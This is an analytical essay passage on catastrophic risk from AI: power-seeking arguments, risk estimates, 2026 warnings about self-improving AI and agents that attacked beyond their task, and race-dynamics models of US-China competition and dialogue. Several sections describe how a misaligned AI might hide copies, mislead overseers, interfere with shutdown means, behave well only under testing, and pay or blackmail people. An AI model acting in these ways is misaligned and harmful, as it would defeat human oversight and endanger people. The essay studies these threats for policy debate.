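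Words such as "want" and "seek" are shorthand here. Carlsmith requires only that a system's planning be close enough to the way a person plans a journey for the same predictions to work. He then expects it to seek power in a given situation if three conditions hold:

- It is planning towards a goal that differs from what people intended.
- More power would help it to reach that goal.
- Its picture of the world is good enough for it to notice this.

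AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, fails the last condition because it has no information about anything outside the board. Other systems may fail the second, since seizing power is often difficult and takes a lot of resources. A system could also meet all three conditions without seeking power. For example, a system that runs a power grid might wrongly send all the electricity to one town but never generate plans to keep itself switched on, because its training had steered it away from them. Carlsmith therefore treats instrumental convergence as a claim about how real systems will behave, which evidence could refute, and he lists it among the places where his reasoning may mislead.

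This caution answers part of the complaint in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University. The post objects to the idea of machines for which the goal always justifies the means. Omohundro invites that objection by attributing drives to systems "of any design". The objection doesn't apply to the weaker claim that a goal gives a system a reason to seek power, and that training then has to outweigh that reason.

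Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so even a very intelligent machine might go to great trouble for a trivial one. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that people build to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't make it try to win or to reduce poverty.

### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the strongest form of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect every human being to die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

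Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which in effect trained our ancestors to seek energy-rich food by making sugar taste good. People later invented sweeteners that taste sweet but have hardly any energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system's aims to end up about as far from what its makers intended, and they think very few of those aims would be best served by keeping people alive. They also expect humanity to get only one attempt, because engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it. They want an international ban that binds the United States as much as China, because they think no one would survive a race to superintelligence, including the winner.

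A conclusion this strong needs every step to be close to certain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disputed the step from odd aims to single-minded pursuit of them, calling it a "hidden assumption" that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter in the online discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption, and that a system with mathematically complicated goals could still behave that way. The pessimists have indeed argued for it, but today's models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and show a jumble of habits more than one overriding goal, so the argument depends on what further training will do to them.

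### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Others accept the steps but assign a probability to each. Carlsmith, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity, which in his view includes both extinction and a permanent loss of control over our own affairs.

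| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
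| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He presents all of these numbers as subjective estimates. When he used low and high guesses for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

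His original figures make a trillion-dollar disaster about two and a half times as likely as a permanent loss of human power, because he gives people a better than even chance of recovering from the disaster. The figures predate the AI agents of 2026. Someone who thinks those agents have shown the first two premises to be true can multiply the probabilities of the other four, which gives about 10%.

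*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares its claims with Carlsmith's premises and includes a further precondition, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that could tell training from use might behave well in training and differently afterwards.

Other estimates are mostly as high or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to the American news site Common Dreams. Hubinger, at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within a decade. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

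These figures measure different things. Carlsmith counted only power-seeking by AI systems, while some of the survey's questions also covered harm that people might do with AI. The survey is also three years old, a long time in this field, and there are no past cases to check such forecasts against. The figures are good evidence that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they give little support to any particular percentage.

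### The warnings of autumn 2026

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked companies to slow down for two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems had begun helping to build their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. He warned that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

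He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Infobae reports that he compared a possible limit on how fast AI may improve itself with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

A few days later Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reported that when asked how long they had to act, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He told journalists afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. Two congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’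 Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. It would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. If the argument about instrumental convergence is right, a very capable system would have reason to interfere with those means.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, also gave a warning on 22 November. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he had earlier co-written, treats advanced AI largely as a matter of rivalry between states, but this warning was about humanity as a whole. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He rejected the idea that such a system is inevitable, and said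 people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Wang was reacting to news about the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said two days earlier that he had found a proof with Claude. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, and he wrote that many physicists would call the bomb a "homework problem" compared with the hypothesis, as Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports. His comparison is about the difficulty of the problems, and a system that is brilliant at mathematics may still be unable to outwit the people who run it.

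Many people lower down in the industry are also worried. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's post but pointed out that it never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that no superintelligence was coming and that the risk lay in "the technofascists", meaning the people in control. If she is right about superintelligence, the argument that AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands is much weaker, because it depends on systems that can outmatch their operators.

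Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. He wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". So Amodei shares the fear of losing control but doesn't accept that AI is equally dangerous in everyone's hands, because he thinks it is much safer when its builders are careful.

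The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future systems. He and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to be careful enough, but neither thinks that building AI in America makes it safe.

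### What a missile does not do

A warhead has no aims, and Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up and contain, isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system that had gone wrong might hide copies of itself from the people trying to stop it, or mislead them about what it was doing.

Missiles also do not copy themselves. Each new missile requires metal, fuel and a factory, while a new copy of an AI model needs only a suitable computer. Germs and computer viruses copy themselves too, and Carlsmith considers them a closer analogy to AI than nuclear contamination, though neither can plan.

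Unlike missiles, AI systems increasingly help to design their successors. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that there may be fewer than 100 top researchers behind the biggest advances. A company with an AI system as capable as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

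Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports sceptical reactions to that finding, including the suggestion that Anthropic's spending on computing power explains much of the progress. The writer distinguishes using AI to help with AI research, which people have long done, from handing the research over to AI, which he opposes. Amodei said in his November essay that models could not yet build their successors without people. This difference between AI and missiles is therefore still partly a forecast.

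A person also decides what a missile should hit, even if it is a homing missile that corrects its own course. An AI agent works out many of its own steps, and OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had named to them.

These differences weaken deterrence. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might have no "return address" for a retaliatory strike. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, argues that governments with nuclear weapons have refrained from using them since 1945, even in bitter conflicts, and concludes that unchecked AI is the greater threat. His comparison is loose, because he counts lost jobs and online fraud among AI's harms. Still, the restraint he describes came from governments whose cities could be destroyed in retaliation, and nobody knows what would similarly restrain an AI system.

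The economist Noah Smith, who introduces Fist and Khan's essay on his blog, thinks that who starts a catastrophe may be a secondary question. He fears that a lone nihilist, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI agent might release a virus designed with AI. Better security at biological laboratories would help in all three cases. But a law about who may use a model could stop the cult but not an agent that had already escaped human control.

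### Drives and evolution

LeCun and Zador say the drive to dominate comes from human evolution, which AI doesn't share. Carlsmith replies that the argument for AI seeking power relies on power being useful, not on human nature, and that power is as useful to a machine as to an animal that evolved. This reply succeeds against the objection as LeCun and Pinker usually put it.

A better version of the objection is that engineers can train a system not to seek power, whereas evolution never tried to stop our ancestors from seeking it. Most people rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want, perhaps because others taught them early not to, which is some evidence that such training can work. Carlsmith answers that murder seldom serves a person's aims anyway, and that people in lawless places consider it more often. He also points out that hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a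 billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, an AI that doesn't seek power while it is hard to get may do so once it becomes easy.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that training has not yet removed the behaviour. According to Infobae, Amodei blamed Anthropic's own cases partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments, the practice settings in which models learn. Engineers seem able to repair that kind of fault, but it is not known whether such repairs would still work on a system more capable than the engineers.

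### Dependence on people and hardware

AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair and supply with electricity. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and nobody could build one in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that people decide how much power a capable system gets. Carlsmith also writes that going from seeking power to getting it is far from trivial, especially on a large scale.

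People who fear autonomous AI reply that it would not need its own factory at first. It could steal money or computing time, pay people to work for it, including some who would not ask questions, and persuade or blackmail others. They add that as companies and armies automate their factories, vehicles and weapons, fewer tasks will need a person who might refuse. A system could also behave well for years and act only when conditions had improved.

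These answers show that an AI system's dependence on people does not guarantee safety, but they do not show that such a system would succeed. Criminals and spies already try most of these methods, and police forces and rival states often stop them. An AI system that killed everyone in the next few years would lose its electricity soon afterwards, so dependence is a strong reason to doubt extinction in the near future. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the threat from the botnet that Amodei described, which would run on ordinary computers that people keep powered for their own reasons and could not easily all switch off at once.

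### Whether anyone can test the argument beforehand

Researchers can test whether training produces aims that nobody intended, and whether AI agents gather resources or resist shutdown when they get the chance. Andreessen's complaint that the pessimists had no testable hypothesis was therefore too sweeping. Carlsmith isn't more pessimistic partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people before a large one. He recalls that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Hinton called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl". But warnings don't always suffice. For example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and agreed about global warming in the 1980s, yet emissions kept rising.

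The last step of the argument is much harder to test. Tests on a weak system cannot show what a stronger one would do, and a strong one might behave well only for as long as that served its purpose. A safe system and a dangerous one that hid its aims could therefore get the same results in every test. This limits what good results can prove, but it is not evidence of danger. The claim cannot be disproved if bad behaviour counts as confirmation and good behaviour counts as deception, so the pessimists need to say what would change their minds. A reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings would be one candidate.

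Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might turn the whole Earth into computers. Claude seems to have helped with a proof, and nobody has reported that it seized any resources to do so. This is mild evidence against the crudest version of the argument, that an AI given any hard goal will immediately try to seize control. But a mathematician was working alongside Claude and could have stopped the work at any time. An agent that ran unattended for months, with money and internet access, would be a harder test.

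## The case that the race against hostile states adds to the danger

Letting an AI agent run for months with its own money and internet access would be a risky experiment, and a careful developer might refuse to do it. The same developer might go ahead if they thought a rival abroad was about to do it first. People who see the race itself as a hazard worry about decisions like this. Their argument depends on only two claims, that moving faster makes AI development less safe and that fear of a rival makes people move faster. They can hold this view without believing that AI systems will develop aims of their own or that foreign governments are harmless.

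### The security dilemma

A government that feels unsafe usually arms itself. Its neighbour can see the arms but not the motive, so it arms as well. Both can end up poorer and no safer this way, even if each wants only to be left alone. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in the early years of the cold war.

The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. A coal mine turned into an air-raid shelter is clearly defensive, but an AI model that finds flaws in software can protect American banks or break into Chinese ones. A senior official from each country has described his own side's AI as protection and the other side's as a threat. China's minister of state security cited the hacking abilities of American models as a danger to his country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve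 humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Chips show the same pattern. American officials restrict sales of advanced chips to keep them from the Chinese army, and Chinese officials fund a domestic chip industry so that they no longer depend on American permission. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still get because they were trying to build their own. Trump made a similar point that day, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

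Reassuring a rival is difficult in this situation. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that Washington would "insist on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". A Chinese planner could believe both statements and still want more weapons, because a balance that favours the United States puts China at a disadvantage. Meetings about particular dangers may reassure him more. In November, officers from both countries met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces.

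The security dilemma doesn't explain every rivalry. If one government intends conquest, its neighbour is right to arm, and reassurance may encourage the aggressor. Anyone who blames the race for the danger therefore has to judge what the rival wants.

### The model in Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

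- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a matter of luck and lies anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

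A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case has *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning, compared with seeing a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

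*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because when skill matters more, a team gains less by skimping.

The table shows results from the formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and his co-authors solved, with *μ* set at 2. At that value, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

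| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

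Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a stronger reason to gamble than one that knows nothing, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. Public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge, when enmity is low and skill matters little.

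Based on these results, they suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, merge into joint projects or agree on common aims. They also suggest that teams sometimes keep their capabilities secret, but note that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreement, harder.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is one finishing line, that the winner takes everything, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that no team can pause halfway to see how the others are doing. It can still show whether each factor raises or lowers the danger, and the directions it gives for enmity and the number of teams are plausible well beyond those assumptions.

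The advice about secrecy is much less well supported. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically reduce safety if they are close. In their model, public information is less risky than private information unless even a small lead makes victory very likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

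Fudenberg and Koh also found that a race can continue forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. So the race is most likely to continue if the competitors believe it is fairly safe, whether or not they are right.

### A rival that has fallen behind

The race in the 2013 model happens all at once, but a real race lasts years, and states learn as they go. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states whose technical knowledge grows unpredictably. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a powerful version that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. A disaster harms both states.

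Stafford and his co-authors found that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how far behind the second state is and how much it hates losing. A state with no realistic chance of winning stops cutting corners, because the risk would gain it nothing. A moderately hostile state also avoids cutting corners until it has caught up. But a very hostile state that is slightly behind cuts corners, because it has a chance of winning only if it takes risks. If it catches up, the danger to both sides falls.

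They also found that safer technology can sometimes increase the danger. If engineers make a risky version somewhat safer, a state that had avoided it may decide to use it, much as drivers may take bends faster after fitting better brakes. Past a certain point, further improvements reduce the total risk, so the finding is not an argument against safety research. But it suggests that two rivals who share safety methods should also agree on what they will not build.

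Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Early unsafe choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind appeared to encourage further unsafe choices. Participants' general appetite for risk did not explain the results.

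This fits the theory, but the data did not support a comparison between levels of risk that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Their explanation of the choices is therefore an interpretation that other researchers need to test. People playing a laboratory game also don't have to consider generals, intelligence reports or voters.

### An illustrative calculation

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows what the decision to race depends on. A safe win is worth 1 to the home side, a safe win for the rival is worth 1 − *e* and a disaster is worth 0. If *d* is the chance of disaster and *w* is the home side's chance of winning, the expected value to the home side is

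(1 − *d*) × (1 − (1 − *w*) × *e*)

The first part is the chance of avoiding disaster. The second is the average value of a safe outcome, where a win by the rival is worth *e* less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on promises by AI firms to share very large profits, uses a formula of the same form.

| Home side's choice | Chance of disaster | Chance of winning | Value if *e* = 1 | Value if *e* = 0.2 |
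|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| Racing | 15% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.816 |

Racing is better if the rival's win would be as bad as a disaster, even though racing triples the chance of disaster. Caution is better if the rival's win would be only a fifth as bad. The two choices break even when *e* is about 0.33. Two advisers could therefore agree about every technical risk and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how bad a world led by the rival would be.

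The formula applies the same chance of disaster whoever wins. In the 2013 model the danger depends on the winner's own precautions, so a careless rival needs a separate figure. With *d*₁ as the risk if the home side wins and *d*₂ as the risk if the rival wins, the value is

*w* × (1 − *d*₁) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *d*₂) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the rival runs a 30% risk of disaster whatever the home side does. At *e* = 1 nothing changes, because the rival's win was already worth nothing. At *e* = 0.2, racing becomes the better choice, worth 0.792 against 0.755 for caution. The break-even value of *e* falls from 0.33 to about 0.02. Even someone who fears AI and hardly minds which country wins now has a reason to race, as long as he is right that his own side's engineers are much more careful.

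That result assumes that the rival doesn't react. Suppose instead that the rival can also speed up, and that doing so raises its own risk of disaster to 40% and cancels the home side's advantage.

| What the two sides do | Home side's chance of winning | Value if *e* = 0.2 | Value if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50% | 0.755 | 0.475 |
| Only the home side races | 80% | 0.792 | 0.68 |
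| Both race | 50% | 0.665 | 0.425 |
| Only the rival races | 20% | 0.574 | 0.19 |

The home side scores higher by racing, whatever the rival does, but it scores lower when both race than when both hold back. When the same is true for the rival, game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The home side's choice is easier if its own restraint affects the rival's. Against a rival that would hold back unless provoked, racing at *e* = 0.2 is worthwhile only if the chance of provoking it is below about 29%. At *e* = 1 the figure is about 80%, so a government that regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe may race even when it expects the rival to follow. If the rival will race regardless, holding back alone is the worst choice in the table. The home side's best choice therefore depends a good deal on whether the rival is reacting to it or would have raced anyway.

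### Whether the race creates its own threat

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a country races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, its opponents become more likely to race too. They accept that those who favour racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but reply that this description leaves out much of the danger of racing and may exaggerate the benefits of winning. After accounting for these points and the effect on opponents, they conclude that racing is not in a country's own interest.

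Some evidence suggests that the American and Chinese governments react to each other. The Trump administration's AI plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase likely to alarm most Chinese officials, and China's spending on chips has grown alongside American restrictions. But China's 2017 AI plan, published years before the broad American chip controls of 2022, already aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The economic motives behind it would probably have remained under a friendlier American policy. American restraint might slow China's efforts, or make them less secretive, without ending them.

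Other critics think the threat is mostly a sales pitch. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* says that executives and officials use the threat to justify construction that voters dislike. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The article's best example is the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build an enormous data centre in Utah against strong local opposition. He said on CNN that anyone who wanted China to take over should "just stop building data centers". The article also quotes Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments. He told people worried about surveillance that they would have "far fewer rights if America's not in the lead".

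The article shows that people with money at stake find the China argument useful, and the polls suggest why they need such an argument. But the article doesn't show that the argument is false. It even mentions that China "brought Hong Kong to heel" and has projected power in the South China Sea. It also treats the thin results of the September summit as a sign that the leaders don't believe their own warnings. Governments that feared each other would also struggle to agree, so the thin results don't favour either explanation.

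A race between two countries is only part of the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can each go ahead alone, the least cautious may decide for everyone. Probably few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, so an agreement between the United States and China would be more useful than one might expect from the count. But it would have to cover all the companies inside both countries.

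### Spending a lead on safety

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the 2026 book *The Bitter Struggle*, about superintelligence and the great powers, accepts much of the worry about racing. According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he still argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. A developer can stop to investigate a strange test result without losing its lead if its rival is two years behind, but not if the rival is a few weeks behind.

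The model from 2013 supports him here. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader half a unit ahead takes half of full precautions, and one a whole unit ahead can be completely safe. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of half a unit is enough for complete safety. A government could therefore reach the same level of safety with a bigger lead or a less hostile rival.

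But the lead may not last. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said America had an advantage but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies a rival in that position as the most dangerous kind if it is also very hostile. Most estimates of the lead are in months, so a government that stopped for long would use it up. It would also need to know how far ahead it was, which is hard when the other side's best systems are secret.

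The leading country may also choose not to use its lead to make AI safer. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Buchanan, by contrast, sees the lead as what allows a country to adopt safety rules.

A national lead doesn't belong to any one company, either. An American developer that pauses for three months will probably lose customers to another American developer before it loses any to a Chinese one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that found that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. In a small practical example, Anthropic committed itself to a much shorter waiting period for new models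 than Amodei recommended. A law that bound all American companies equally would remove much of this pressure, and Buchanan's argument is considerably weaker without such a law.

Restrictions on chips may slow China, but they also give its leaders a reason to think the United States means to keep their country down. Washington would then gain time but lose trust, both of which are factors in the 2013 formula.

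Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the leading state share some of its technical discoveries with a state that is behind, which in return agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcement if both states gain by keeping it. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, because a state that is close behind may prefer to try to win the race, and one that is far behind has little to offer. The US could therefore miss the best time for such a bargain by waiting for a larger lead.

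### What Chinese leaders have asked for

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. Xi raised the subject again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI stays "under human control", and CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs* reports the same request. So China's leader has publicly accepted that losing control of AI is a danger, one that Trump called a hoax in September.

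In these remarks Xi asked for AI to be safe but did not propose slowing its development. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not propose that either when a journalist asked him on 28 September whether a dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 suggests that it wants to build quickly.

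Xi's position can be read cynically. A country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the country ahead, and Putin had the same incentive when he objected to a monopoly on AI in 2017. China would also have more influence in the United Nations than in a club of rich democracies. The Chinese government controls what its citizens may read and requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", so it is likely to want "control" of AI to include control over what AI says.

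Still, the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in avoiding systems that nobody can control, because they would threaten its rule. Its sincerity also matters less if each side can check what the other does. In the illustrative calculation above, both sides can prefer holding back together without trusting each other's motives, but each has to be able to see that the other is holding back.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, said that the Chinese army had sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An army that wants to outpace its enemy has a reason to let software make more of the decisions, even if its president endorses human control.

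### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The United States and China had held talks on AI before. Diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks of September 2026 began as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue within those negotiations took place during the eighth round of economic consultations.

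After Xi's visit, the two governments announced a more permanent dialogue on AI, and each published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American version. Both governments said they would use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

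On 10 November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to a description of the security dilemma. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

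After returning from Asia, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a marked change, as he had said that regulation would help China to lead. According to KJZZ, he did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' meeting but no separate session of the dialogue.

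Bessent said the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This was the most specific result of the talks, but no written statement released afterward included it, according to VOA. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. The 2024 understanding was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

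Much depends on how "major" and "involved" are defined. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved in the decision. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He thought people should first work out concrete cases in which an AI error might start or widen a war.

Contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces have also grown. The Korea Times reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November. The two militaries were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed with each other. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

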